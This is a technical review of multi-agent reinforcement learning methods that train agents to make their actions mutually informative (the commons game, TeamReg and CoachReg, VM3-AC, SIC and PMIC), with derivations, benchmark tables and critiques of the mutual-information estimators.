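Here $\theta$ denotes the policy network's parameters, $V$ agent $i$'s own expected total reward, $a^{(-i)}$ the other agents' actions, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the weights. Under a sum, dependence raises the score even when the agent earns no reward. With both weights at 1, a policy with no reward and 1 bit of dependence scores higher than one with half a point of reward and no dependence, while a product gives both zero.

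There are practical reasons for the change. While dependence is close to zero, better harvesting would hardly raise the product of dependence and $J$, so agents would learn little from it at the start. An agent that trains separately also cannot observe how well the whole group is doing, so its own reward replaces $J$. But the objective then leaves out what the other agents gain, so any benefit to the group must be indirect.

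### From a view of the game to a gradient

Cuervo and Alzate used a relative of Harvest called the commons game. Ten agents collect apples on a grid, and each apple is worth 1 point. An agent sees a square of 9 × 9 cells centred on itself. It can stay still, move in four directions, turn left or right, or fire a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. There is no penalty for firing. A picked apple grows back with a probability of 10% per step if more than four apples remain within two cells, 5% if three or four remain, 1% if one or two remain, and never if none do.

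Each agent first compresses what it sees. One encoder turns the view into 32 numbers, from which a decoder must reconstruct the whole view. A second encoder turns those 32 numbers into 16, from which another decoder must reconstruct only the other agents. Cuervo and Alzate trained both encoders on ten million views from agents that moved at random, then left them unchanged. The agent's estimate of the state, $\hat s_t$, combines the current 32 numbers with a memory network's summary of earlier views.

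The "social critic" estimates mutual information using substitutes for the actions themselves. In place of the agent's own action it takes $p_t$, the probabilities that the policy gives to the eight actions, because these can change by small amounts and so have a gradient, unlike a discrete sampled action. In place of the neighbours' actions it takes $y_{t+1}$, the 16-number code for the other agents in the next view, because what the neighbours have just done can be roughly inferred from where they end up. The code stays the same size however many neighbours there are, so the method needs no separate model of each agent.

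A neural network $F$ gives each pair $(p_t, y_{t+1})$ a score. It learns to tell genuine pairs, which occurred together in the game, from artificial pairs in which the program has tried to break the link. Cuervo and Alzate took the formula from Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, who used it to train image encoders:

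$$\hat I = \max_F\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}\big[-\zeta(-F)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{artificial}}\big[\zeta(F)\big]\Big\},\qquad \zeta(z)=\ln(1+e^z).$$

The function $\zeta$ is the softplus, a smooth curve that is close to zero for very negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large $z$. Both terms become clearer if one reads the score as a probability, $1/(1+e^{-F})$, that the pair is genuine. The first term is then the average logarithm of the probability that $F$ gives to the right answer on genuine pairs, and the second does the same for artificial pairs. Maximising the sum is ordinary training of a yes-or-no classifier. (Cuervo and Alzate's printed version has an extra minus sign in front of the first term, which would train $F$ to give genuine pairs low scores. It is probably a misprint.)

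For the two walkers in a corridor, who match 90% of the time, the best score for a pair of steps is the logarithm of how often the pair occurs divided by how often it would occur by chance. This is $\ln 1.8 \approx 0.59$ for a match and $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$ for a mismatch. With these scores, $\hat I \approx -1.18$. If the walkers were independent, $F$ could not separate genuine from artificial pairs better than chance, and $\hat I$ would be $-2\ln 2 \approx -1.39$. The dependence therefore raises $\hat I$ by 0.20, which is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the genuine and artificial pairs. The mutual information is larger, at 0.37 in the natural logarithms used by the formula, or 0.53 bits.

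As written, the formula cannot exceed zero. Cuervo and Alzate report positive values, so their program presumably adds $2\ln 2$, which would make the value zero under independence. Either way, their figures do not measure mutual information in bits.

Hjelm and colleagues wanted to raise mutual information and did not need its exact value, so they could train with a Jensen–Shannon measure instead. They found this measure more stable than a standard bound on mutual information. When they computed the measure and mutual information for thousands of random distributions, the two rose and fell nearly together. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) later proved that raising the Jensen–Shannon measure also raises a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information.

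The artificial pairs are a weaker point. The usual method is to shuffle the data, pairing $p_t$ from one moment with $y_{t+1}$ from another. Cuervo and Alzate instead trained a further network, $Y$, to predict the next code from the agent's state and action, and averaged its predictions over all eight actions. This average probably differs from any real view, because it is smoother and lacks the neighbours' unpredictable moves. If so, $F$ could learn to detect averages and indicate dependence even where there is none.

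Once $F$ has learned its scores, the program can calculate how a small change in each action probability would alter them, and how a small change in each parameter of the policy would alter the probabilities. The policy can therefore follow the gradient of the estimate directly. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} - c_I\,\hat I,$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary loss of PPO. This makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, limits how far the policy can move in one update, and includes a small bonus for entropy, which keeps the agent trying different actions. The weight $c_I$ was 0.1. With $c_I = 0$ the agent is an ordinary PPO learner, and this was the baseline.

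Each network has to learn from the others while they are changing. When all of them changed at the same rate, training often failed to converge. Cuervo and Alzate therefore recommend updating $Y$ at least as often as $F$, and the policy least often, so that the estimate can adjust to the current policy before the policy changes again.

### Ten harvesters on a commons

Cuervo and Alzate ran each system 30 times for 10 million steps. At the end of training the averages were as follows:

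| Measure | PPO baseline | With the mutual-information term |
|---|---|---|
| Utility (apples per agent) | 211.8 | 293.4 |
| Equity (1 means equal shares) | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Peace (share of time agents are in play) | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Apples standing on the map, average per step | 85 | 99 |
| Estimated mutual information, at its peak | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Cooperation index | 3.0 | 14.5 |

The gap in utility is about 25 times its standard error, too large to be due to chance, and utility varied much less between runs with the extra term. The improvement also looks like cooperation, in the sense of a better outcome for all ten agents. Baseline agents spent about half their time out of the game because others had shot them. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they picked about 0.42 apples per step in play, compared with about 0.36 for agents trained with the extra term. The latter thus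 seem to have gained by shooting one another less, while each harvested a little more slowly and left more apples to regrow.

In both systems, agents first learned to pick faster and faster until they outpaced regrowth, and utility fell to its lowest point after about one million steps. They then began using the beam. The systems clearly diverged only after about 2.7 million steps, when peace declined in the baseline and recovered in the other. The estimated mutual information peaked soon afterwards, at about 3.1 million steps, and then fell while utility kept rising, which we would not expect if dependence tracked cooperation throughout training.

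Cuervo and Alzate attribute the fall to the agents' declining entropy, which limits mutual information. But they measure entropy as the policy's randomness within each situation, whereas the limit depends on how varied an agent's actions are over the whole game. An agent that always goes north in one situation and always south in another has no randomness in either, yet its actions can still carry one bit of information.

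The same confusion affects the cooperation index. For this game they define it as

$$\psi = \frac{\bar I}{\bar H}\,U,$$

where $\bar I$ is the average estimate, $\bar H$ the average entropy of the policies and $U$ the utility. As policies become more decisive, $\bar H$ approaches zero and the index can grow without limit, even if neither dependence nor utility changes. The index also contains the quantity that one of the two systems trained to raise. It came out nearly five times as high for that system, but utility was higher by a factor of only about 1.4. The remaining factor of 3.5 comes from the ratio of estimated dependence to entropy. The index therefore adds little evidence of cooperation to the measures of utility, equity and peace, which no part of the training objective copies directly.

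### What the term may have rewarded

Cuervo and Alzate conclude that raising mutual information between agents helped cause cooperation in this game. The two systems they compared differed only in the weight $c_I$, so adding the term did cause the improvement. It is less clear whether it did so by making the agents' actions depend on each other. The problems below are inferred from the design, and no experiment has measured how much each contributed.

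Because the view is centred on the agent, its own movement changes the code for its neighbours. Suppose a neighbour always starts two cells to the east and stands still. On half the occasions the agent's policy is certain to choose east, and on the other half it is certain to choose west. In the next view the neighbour appears one cell away after a move east and three cells away after a move west, so the action probabilities and the next view share 1 bit of mutual information even though the neighbour has done nothing. An agent could therefore raise the estimate by moving decisively when others are in sight.

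The estimate can also rise when an agent reacts to where its neighbours already are. The next view usually resembles the present one, so if a policy acts differently near a crowd than in open space, its probabilities will vary with the next view. All of the true dependence between $p_t$ and $y_{t+1}$ must come from differences between situations, because the agent's estimated state fully determines the probabilities.

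Reacting to neighbours may be what helps on a commons, where crowding destroys the apples. If so, the term succeeds because it makes the policy respond to other agents, and a simpler objective might work as well, such as training the policy network to predict where the neighbours will be.

Using probabilities in place of actions can also exaggerate weak effects. Suppose an agent chooses left with probability 0.51 when a neighbour is about to go left and 0.49 when it is about to go right, and the two cases are equally likely. The mutual information calculated exactly from the probabilities is 1 bit, because the agent's probability of choosing left reveals which way the neighbour is about to go. Using the actions instead gives about 0.0003 bits. A small neural network would probably not detect such a small difference in probability, but effects of intermediate strength will still look stronger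 than they are.

Another possibility is that the term worked by encouraging exploration. Cuervo and Alzate note that raising mutual information also raises entropy, which they use to explain why their system learned more slowly at first. In Cleanup, Xiang and colleagues found that a general curiosity bonus did about as well as the influence reward. A commons-game experiment with a larger entropy bonus or a curiosity bonus would have helped distinguish between these explanations. Cuervo and Alzate did not compare their term with any other auxiliary objective, and they tested it in one game.

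They also acknowledge that all ten agents had the same design, that the population never changed, and that they did not test how sensitive the result is to the choice of networks and training settings. The second encoder needs pictures that show only the other agents, which are easy to produce in a grid game but hard to get in many other settings.

### How far to trust a neural estimate

Even with the right variables, it is hard to estimate mutual information from samples. Many neural estimators work by finding a lower bound. The best known, MINE, trains a network $T$ to maximise

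$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\big[e^{T}\big],$$

which, with exact averages, cannot exceed the true mutual information whatever $T$ is. A badly trained network gives a loose bound. That is acceptable when the aim is to raise dependence, since the true value must be at least as high as the bound. It is a poor basis for lowering dependence, because the bound can fall while the true value stays where it was, and for that purpose researchers use upper-bound estimators.

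The guarantee weakens with a finite number of samples. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that without assumptions about the distributions, no method can certify with high confidence more than about $\ln N$ nats of mutual information from $N$ samples. Each of Cuervo and Alzate's training batches has 1,000 steps, which puts the limit at about 7 nats, or 10 bits. A choice among eight actions carries at most 3 bits, so this limit is unlikely to be the main difficulty for agents with few actions.

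The noise in an estimate also grows with the true value. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that for MINE and a related estimator the variance with $n$ samples is at least about

$$\frac{2^{I}-1}{n},$$

with $I$ in bits, even if the network has learned the ideal scores. With 1,000 samples, the typical error at 1 bit is then at least 0.05 bits, which is tolerable. At 10 bits it is about 1.5 bits. Song and Ermon also checked whether estimators obey basic rules, for example that independent variables give zero and that two independent copies of a pair give twice the information of one. On images, none of the estimators they tried passed every check. They add that an estimate which is wrong by a constant factor can still serve for training, where only the direction of change matters.

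*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared several families of estimators and found that none was best in every case. Networks that learn to separate genuine from artificial pairs stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when mutual information was low, but they could not estimate high values. In low dimensions, older methods that compare each point with its nearest neighbours and train no network were more accurate. The networks also did badly on raw colour photographs, but were nearly perfect once an encoder had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers.

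The Jensen–Shannon approach also has trouble with complicated data. In tests reported in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025), an estimator based on it performed about as well as the best estimators on simple, normally distributed data, but did worse on images and text.

By these standards, Cuervo and Alzate's critic had a fairly easy task. Its inputs were eight probabilities and a code of 16 numbers, and the dependence was apparently weak. Overfitting, in which a network fits chance patterns in its sample as if they were dependence, is a more serious concern. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, trained estimators on data whose true mutual information was 4 bits. The estimate on the training data rose past 4 bits with no bend in the curve to mark the error, while the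 estimate on fresh data rose for a time and then collapsed. No fixed number of passes through the data was reliable. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend stopping training where the fresh-data estimate peaks, then repeating the calculation on smaller subsets to check whether the result depends on sample size. With these precautions, they recovered the right value from only 256 samples of 500-dimensional data, which was possible because ten hidden variables generated all the dependence.

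Cuervo and Alzate trained $F$ for ten passes over each batch of 1,000 steps and do not describe a check on fresh data. Successive steps of a game are also much alike, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent samples. Some of the resulting estimation errors should affect both systems equally, which makes the tenfold difference between them more believable than either value alone. But only one system trained its policies to raise the output of $F$, and this training may lead them to exploit errors in $F$ as well as to increase dependence. One could test for this by freezing the finished policies, recording new games and training a new estimator on those games.

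### Coordination as a guide to the search

Cuervo and Alzate suggest why agents with selfish rewards do better when they are also trained to increase the dependence between their actions. Ordinary learners may get stuck among competitive policies with little dependence, where every small change leaves the agent that tries it worse off. The extra term would change the gradient of the training objective so that small steps can lead away from those policies.

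Roy, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a related argument about teams. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, three football players who can each take 21 actions have 9,261 joint actions, most of them useless. If good joint actions are rare, agents that explore separately may never find one. Encouraging them to coordinate narrows the search to combinations of actions that fit together.

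They illustrate this with a very simple game. Two agents act as the two wheels of a vehicle on a track. Each chooses forward or back, and the vehicle moves only if they choose the same. They lose a point for every step until they reach the end. In a second version, a built-in module reinterprets the second agent's choice as "agree with the first agent" or "disagree". The available joint actions are the same, but on tracks of 5, 10 and 20 positions the agents learned much faster with the module. Without it, whether the second agent's choice of "forward" works depends on what the first agent does. With it, disagreeing always leaves the vehicle where it is, so the second agent can learn one rule that holds at every position.

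In the example, when the second agent has learned to agree but the first still tries both directions equally often, their actions share 1 bit of mutual information. Once the first agent has learned to go forward every time, they share none. So dependence helps the pair find the solution but disappears once they have learned it. This fits the commons game, where estimated dependence peaked early and fell as the harvest improved. The example gives a reason to raise dependence during training, but no reason to expect more of it in a team that has finished learning.

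The module works because it passes the first agent's choice to the second, which separate agents cannot normally rely on. Roy and colleagues therefore devised two methods that act only during training. In TeamReg, each agent learns to predict its teammates' actions from its own observation, and each also learns to act as its teammates predict. The objective for agent $i$ is

$$J_i = J_i^{\text{reward}} - \lambda_1\sum_j E_{i\to j} - \lambda_2\sum_j E_{j\to i},$$

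where $E_{i\to j}$ is the error of $i$'s predictions about $j$. The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how hard an agent tries to predict others, and $\lambda_2$ how hard it tries to be predictable.

Smaller prediction errors do not always mean higher mutual information, because agents that always did the same thing would be perfectly predictable and still share no information. *CoLF* (2026), a method for robots that carry an object together, partly avoids this problem. One robot leads and knows the goal, while the follower sees only its surroundings. The follower is trained with an additional loss to predict the leader's action from what it sees, which raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two. This loss does not train the leader, so it does not push the leader to repeat the same action.

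The other method, CoachReg, gives each agent several sub-policies. During training, a "coach" that receives every agent's observations picks one sub-policy for all the agents, and each agent learns to pick the same one from its own observation. In tests, where there is no coach, the agents still switched between sub-policies together, so they had learned to recognise the same situations without communicating.

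Roy and colleagues added each method to MADDPG, a standard way of training teams in which a central network evaluates joint actions. The average returns over ten runs, with standard errors, were:

| Task | MADDPG | With TeamReg | With CoachReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out over landmarks | 159 ± 6 | 216 ± 12 | 210 ± 12 |
| Bounce a ball to a target | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 5.8 ± 1.3 | 7.4 ± 1.2 |
| Chase a prey | 834 ± 80 | 917 ± 90 | 949 ± 54 |
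| Reach separate goals while tied together | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 8.8 ± 0.9 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Football, three attackers against two defenders | 0.004 ± 0.002 | 0.006 ± 0.003 | 0.088 ± 0.017 |

CoachReg has the better record, with clear gains when the agents had separate goals and in football, where it was the only method that learned to score with any regularity. Its gain in the landmark task probably has nothing to do with coordination, because agents that chose among sub-policies independently scored 221. TeamReg clearly succeeded only in the landmark task, since its gain with the ball is smaller than the margin of error. In the landmark task, agents that predicted their teammates without trying to be predictable scored 183, so predictability seems to have contributed. But the prediction errors grew again as the agents started to master the task. Roy and colleagues explain that the reward then outweighed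 the additional terms, which is consistent with predictability mainly guiding the early search.

The task with separate goals is the closest of the five to a social dilemma. An elastic link joins two agents, and each earns reward by reaching its own landmark, so they can pull against each other or take turns. TeamReg cut the return by half. An agent that acts as its partner expects helps a partner with the same goal, but it may be giving way to a partner with a different one. CoachReg also makes agents act in step, but it selects the joint behaviour for its returns to both of them, and it raised the result by 70%. Roy and colleagues warn that agents can coordinate unproductively, and that an attacker who took control of one agent could use its teammates' responsiveness to steer them.

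## Raising dependence only when it pays

When agents with separate policies act simultaneously, training can make their actions in a given state depend on each other only if the agents share something that the state does not contain. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two cars at a junction, where one should go while the other stops, and each should go half the time. Drivers who toss separate coins succeed only half the time. If both can see a signal that changes with the clock, they can succeed every time, even though the signal contains no information about the traffic.

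Several methods give agents a signal of this kind and train them to use it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2022) object in *PMIC* that agents can depend on each other just as strongly in a poor joint routine as in a good one, and that rewarding dependence everywhere can keep them in the poor one. *PMIC* proposes raising dependence in a team's better episodes and lowering it in the worse ones.

### A random input for the whole team

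Kim and colleagues built their method, VM3-AC, around a shared signal. The fullest account is by Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At every step the training program draws the signal, a random vector $z$, and gives it to all the agents. They choose separately given the state and $z$, so for an observer who knows only the state, the probability of a pair of actions is an average over the values of $z$:

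$$p(a^i,a^j|s)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi^i(a^i|s,z)\,\pi^j(a^j|s,z)\big].$$

If $z$ is a coin toss and two walkers in a corridor both step left on heads and right on tails, their steps share 1 bit of information even though the state never changes. The influence reward instead creates dependence by having one agent act first or affect what another does a step later. Kim and colleagues consider this too slow for tasks such as a wolf pack closing in on prey, where the wolves should all move at once.

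The quantity to raise is

$$I(a^i;a^j|s)=H(a^j|s)-H(a^j|a^i,s).$$

The second term requires the true probability of $j$'s action given $i$'s, $p(a^j|a^i,s)$, which is hard to compute. VM3-AC therefore trains a network $q(a^j|a^i,s)$ to approximate it. For any such network,

$$-H(a^j|a^i,s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a^j|a^i,s)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

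$$I(a^i;a^j|s)\ \ge\ H(a^j|s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a^j|a^i,s)\big].$$

The better $q$ predicts, the closer the bound comes to the true value. The same bound holds with the two agents exchanged, and VM3-AC uses both directions. With $N$ agents, agent $i$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_t+\beta H(a^i_t|s_t)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j\ne i}\big[\log q(a^i_t|a^j_t,s_t)+\log q(a^j_t|a^i_t,s_t)\big]\Big).$$

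The entropy term rewards an agent for varying its actions, and the prediction term rewards pairs of agents whose actions predict each other. Either term can be satisfied alone, the first by walkers who choose sides by tossing separate coins and the second by walkers who always keep left. The sum favours walkers who vary their steps together, which Kim and colleagues call correlated exploration.

The program that they actually ran differs from this derivation in the entropy term. $H(a^i|s)$ is the uncertainty about an action for someone who does not know $z$, and it is expensive to compute. They replace it with the entropy of the policy given $z$, and they observe that this approximation works well. But the substitution removes the reward for dependence. Walkers who follow a shared coin have 1 bit of entropy before the toss and none after it, so their score falls from 1 to 0, which is also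 the score of walkers with separate coins. The same happens in general. Since agents choose independently given $z$,

$$H(a^j|s,z)=H(a^j|a^i,s,z)\le H(a^j|a^i,s),$$

and the bound computed in this way can never be positive. Agents that ignore $z$ altogether already reach its maximum of zero. The term may still change how agents explore, but it gives them no reason to prefer dependence to independence.

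### What the shared input contributed

VM3-AC nevertheless did well in tests. Kim and colleagues compared learning curves over seven seeds on four tasks: legged robots that walk together, predators that chase prey, and two tasks in which agents collect treasure or spread out over landmarks. VM3-AC reached higher rewards than MADDPG, the influence reward with a learned model of others, and MAVEN, an earlier method that ties a shared random variable to the agents' later paths. The influence reward and MAVEN both beat the same learner without any such addition, which somewhat supports the broader idea in fully cooperative tasks. VM3-AC's lead was largest with the walking robots and with four predators that had to split into pairs. It also beat five other methods on three battles from the video game StarCraft II that Kim and colleagues had altered to make rewards rarer.

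Early in training, the four predators already set off in pairs, while agents with only an entropy bonus tended to scatter individually. Removing the shared input $z$ lowered the walking robots' reward, though they still did better than robots with only the entropy bonus. This suggests that both the shared input and training agents to predict each other helped.

Its help came during training. Kim and colleagues took finished teams of predators and replaced the random $z$ with its average value, the same at every step. The agents' actions were then independent given what they observed, so their conditional mutual information was zero. The returns hardly changed:

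| Predators | Random shared input | Fixed input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 413 | 409 |
| 3 | 734 | 743 |
| 4 | 1,123 | 1,147 |

A team with one common reward can eventually do as well without the signal as with it. Its expected reward with the signal is an average over the signal's possible values, so at least one value must yield at least the average, and the team can always act as if it had received that value. The signal can still help the team find a good routine, as it did for the predators.

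Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with two agents that must meet while both move upwards. The agents learn to turn a shared random number into movement towards each other, and they still meet when the number is fixed at its average. The number is never negative here, so it works as a steady push, and giving each agent its own random number with the same range would probably have worked as well. The predators that explored in pairs are better evidence that sharing the number matters.

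A signal remains useful to a trained team if an opponent could exploit a fixed routine. Chen and colleagues tested their method, Signal Instructed Coordination (SIC), on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each side consists of two agents with two actions each. Three of the four combinations stand for rock, paper and scissors, and the fourth is never better than paper. A side should play the first three equally often and avoid the fourth. Agents that choose independently cannot do this, because if each sometimes takes its action from the fourth combination, both will sometimes do so at once.

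SIC gives both members of a team the same random vector as a signal and trains another network to recover the vector from the state and their joint action. Reducing that network's error raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the signal and the joint action. Before training, all four combinations of actions came up about equally often, and afterwards each of the three good ones came up about a third of the time. In a four-step version, teams without a signal lost on average to teams with one. The ideal mixture has only about a quarter of a bit of mutual information between the teammates' actions, so a team may need very little dependence even where dependence is essential.

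SIC's gains were modest when two or four predators chased an equal number of prey. Against four kinds of prey in each setting, MADDPG predators scored between 2% and 12% higher with SIC than without it. Removing the mutual-information term lowered the score in all eight comparisons, but no gain is larger than the spread that Chen and colleagues report for the scores. The term rewards dependence on the signal, which doesn't require teammates' actions to depend on each other. If one agent follows the signal and the other never changes its action, the joint action reveals everything about the signal, yet the two agents' actions share no information.

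### A game where safe choices pay badly

In Li and colleagues' Wildlife Rescue game, two agents have 60 steps to reach any of three animals, A, B and C. An agent that catches an animal can hold it for a short time while it waits for its partner. Both agents then receive the same payoff, which depends on where each of them ended up:

| First agent / second agent | A | B | C | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
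| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −30 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| None | −30 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

(One would expect the table to be symmetric, so either the −10 or its counterpart of −30 may be a misprint.)

The best result is for both agents to rescue A. But if the second agent has not learned anything yet and ends up in each of the four columns equally often, the first agent averages −12.25 at A, −11.75 at B and 2.75 at C. C is the only animal that never brings a loss, so an agent that judges its choices by their average results will learn to go there. For either agent, A becomes a better choice than C only when the other agent goes to A more than about 68% of the time, assuming the other agent divides the rest evenly among the other three outcomes.

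The agents can easily move from C to B, since the payoff rises from 5 to 6 and then to 7. They are then trapped at B, because if either agent leaves for A alone, the payoff drops from 7 to −30.

Mutual information does not help to tell these outcomes apart. Treat each agent's choice of animal as its action:

| Behaviour | Mutual information | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each picks A, B or C at random, separately | 0 bits | −2.78 |
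| Both always go to C | 0 bits | 5 |
| Both always go to B | 0 bits | 7 |
| Both pick the same animal, each a third of the time | 1.58 bits | 7.67 |
| Both always go to A | 0 bits | 11 |

The team with the most dependence does far better than agents who choose separately at random, and slightly better than a team stuck at B. But the best team in the table has zero bits of dependence, because it always follows a convention, and the worst behaviour also has zero bits.

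A bonus for dependence can also lead a team to depart from the best convention. Among teams whose members always go to the same animal, the mutual information equals the entropy of their joint choice. If each bit earns a bonus of 1 point, the team with the highest total of points and bonus chooses A, B and C in the proportions $2^{11}:2^7:2^5$. It gives up A about 7% of the time, averages 10.68 points before the bonus, and gains 0.43 bits.

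In practice, Li and colleagues used a much smaller weight in this game, 0.001 after tuning, for both VM3-AC and SIC. At that weight, 1.58 bits on each of 60 steps would add about 0.1 points, which could hardly outweigh the difference between 11 and 7. If the bonus does harm here, it more likely does so while the agents are learning. Li and colleagues argue that once agents begin to meet at B or C, they get better at predicting each other there, and a bonus for dependence strengthens the habit until they stop trying other combinations. A bonus could also help the agents discover A, since agents who vary their choices together avoid the −30 they usually get when they experiment separately. It is unclear from the theory alone which effect is stronger.

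Li and colleagues trained teams with each method and looked at 1,000 episodes from each of ten seeds. Teams trained with VM3-AC or SIC were more likely to end up rescuing B or C than teams trained with PMIC, Li and colleagues' own method. Dependence was also high at B and C by the measures that VM3-AC and SIC use, and in some cases higher than at A. This supports the claim that strong dependence can accompany a poor routine. PMIC's own measure was highest at A, but that is weaker evidence, because PMIC trains its estimator on the team's best episodes and because each method measured a different kind of mutual information.

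### Two stores of episodes

PMIC, short for Progressive Mutual Information Collaboration, sorts past episodes by their return, the total reward they earned. It compares each new episode with the recent average $\bar R$ and with $R_{\text{low}}$, the lowest return in the store of good episodes. An episode with return $R$ enters the good store if

$$R>\max(R_{\text{low}},\bar R),$$

and the bad store otherwise. When the good store is full, a new episode replaces the worst one in it, while the bad store discards its oldest. The standard therefore rises as the team improves. A rescue of B worth 7 points counts as good while the team averages 4 and the worst episode in the good store earned 5. Once the team averages 8, the same rescue counts as bad.

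PMIC also changes what it measures. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid a separate calculation for every pair of agents, and they did not want a shared signal that agents would need after training. They chose the mutual information between the state $s$ and the joint action $u$ of all the agents:

$$I(s;u)=H(u)-H(u_i|s)-H(u_{-i}|u_i,s),$$

where $u_i$ is one agent's action and $u_{-i}$ the actions of the rest. The first term is high when the team as a whole does many different things. The second favours an agent that acts decisively in each state, and the third favours teammates whose actions are predictable from the state and that agent's action.

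Li and colleagues call this a measure of collaboration, but it can be high when agents have nothing to do with each other. For example, two agents in separate rooms might each press a button whenever their own lamp is on, with each lamp independently on half the time. Their joint action shares 2 bits with the state, but their actions share none with each other. When agents act separately, the data-processing inequality guarantees that $I(s;u)$ is at least as large as the mutual information between any two of their actions, but $I(s;u)$ can be much larger. However, $I(s;u)$ avoids the problem of the perfect convention. Agents who always rescue A must set off in different directions depending on where they start, so their movements still carry information about the state.

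For the good store, PMIC trains a network to tell real pairs of state and joint action from shuffled ones. Li and colleagues call this estimator MINE, though their formula is the Jensen–Shannon version that Cuervo and Alzate used. For the bad store, where the aim is to lower the true value, PMIC uses an upper-bound estimator called CLUB:

$$I_{\text{CLUB}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}\big[\log p(u|s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[\log p(u|s)\big].$$

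CLUB takes the average log-probability of the team's actions in the states where they occurred and subtracts their average log-probability in states drawn independently of the actions. The true mutual information subtracts $\mathbb{E}[\log p(u)]$ instead. Since $p(u)$ is the average of $p(u|s)$ over states, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, CLUB subtracts the same amount or less, so it never falls below the true value. For the walkers who match 90% of the time, it gives 1.27 bits against a true value of 0.53. In practice a network must learn $p(u|s)$, and the guarantee then depends on how accurately it does so.

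At each step the agents receive the ordinary reward plus

$$r^{\text{PMIC}}_t=\alpha\,I_{\text{MINE}}(s_t;u_t)-\beta\,I_{\text{CLUB}}(s_t;u_t).$$

The network behind the first term has learned which joint actions went with which states in good episodes, so it gives high values when the agents act much as they did in those episodes. The second term lowers the reward when their actions resemble those in bad episodes. Li and colleagues similarly describe the effect as guidance towards superior behaviour and away from inferior behaviour. The two terms therefore no longer measure how dependent the current team's actions are.

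### Benchmark results and their limits

Li and colleagues added PMIC to MADDPG and trained it with ten seeds on six tasks in a simple simulated world: Wildlife Rescue, a task of covering landmarks, and a chase with 3, 6, 12 or 24 predators. It got higher rewards than every other method on all six. With 24 predators, only PMIC and VM3-AC learned to hunt together, and VM3-AC took three times as long. PMIC also did best on two tasks in which several agents each control some of a simulated robot's joints and cannot see the others' joints, and statistical tests confirmed its advantage there. RODE, then a leading method for StarCraft II, learned faster and performed better with PMIC added, over six maps with five seeds each.

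One of these comparisons was unfair to VM3-AC. In Wildlife Rescue, neither VM3-AC nor MASAC, a related team method with an entropy bonus, caught any animals. Changing the weight of MASAC's entropy term didn't help, but MASAC earned positive rewards once Li and colleagues removed a common device that keeps two estimates of an action's value and uses the lower one. The device prevents overestimates, but most early attempts to rescue A end in a loss, and using the lower estimate obscures the rare success. Adding the device also made MADDPG worse. Li and colleagues removed it from VM3-AC when they analyzed how often agents rescued each animal, so that comparison is more informative.

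PMIC is cheap to run. The times for 1,000 steps with a six-agent robot were as follows:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| MADDPG | 24.4 |
| MADDPG with PMIC | 31.0 |
| MADDPG with SIC | 31.0 |
| MASAC | 41.7 |
| VM3-AC | 182.6 |

The method needs careful tuning. Li and colleagues found that performance suffers if either weight is too large or too small, and the weights they chose differ widely between tasks. In Wildlife Rescue they used 0.001 for good episodes and 0.1 for bad ones, while for the six-agent robot they used 0.1 for good episodes and 0.001 for bad ones. They suggest a higher weight on bad episodes where there are several competing routines, and a higher weight on good ones where small improvements lead smoothly to the best routine. They also tried store sizes from 100 to 10,000, and both extremes hurt performance because a small store contains too few examples and a large one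 keeps outdated ones.

Sorting episodes by return can put bad play in the good store. For example, a team may play badly but earn a high return because its prey happened to start nearby. An episode with a high return can also contain stretches of poor play, so for the robot tasks Li and colleagues divided each episode into stretches of 50 steps and sorted those. They acknowledge that their way of distinguishing good data from bad is simple, and that they have no theory to show that the method converges or finds the best behaviour.

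### Mutual information or sorting by return

PMIC combines a measure of mutual information with a way of selecting experience, and either could be responsible for its success. In the most revealing experiment, a MINE network trained in advance on fixed sets of episodes from Wildlife Rescue guided a new MADDPG team. The team quickly learned to rescue A when both agents in the episodes had rescued A, and settled on C when both had rescued C. Both runs used the same estimator and form of mutual information, so the difference came entirely from the choice of episodes.

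Other ablations support the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues put all the episodes into one ordinary store, the estimators could no longer guide the agents usefully. When they kept the sorting but replaced MINE with an ordinary estimator, performance was about the same. They also saved MINE networks and good stores every 100,000 steps while training a two-agent walking robot. A network trained on the good store gave higher values to later, better episodes, while one trained as in VM3-AC gave much the same value to good and bad episodes.

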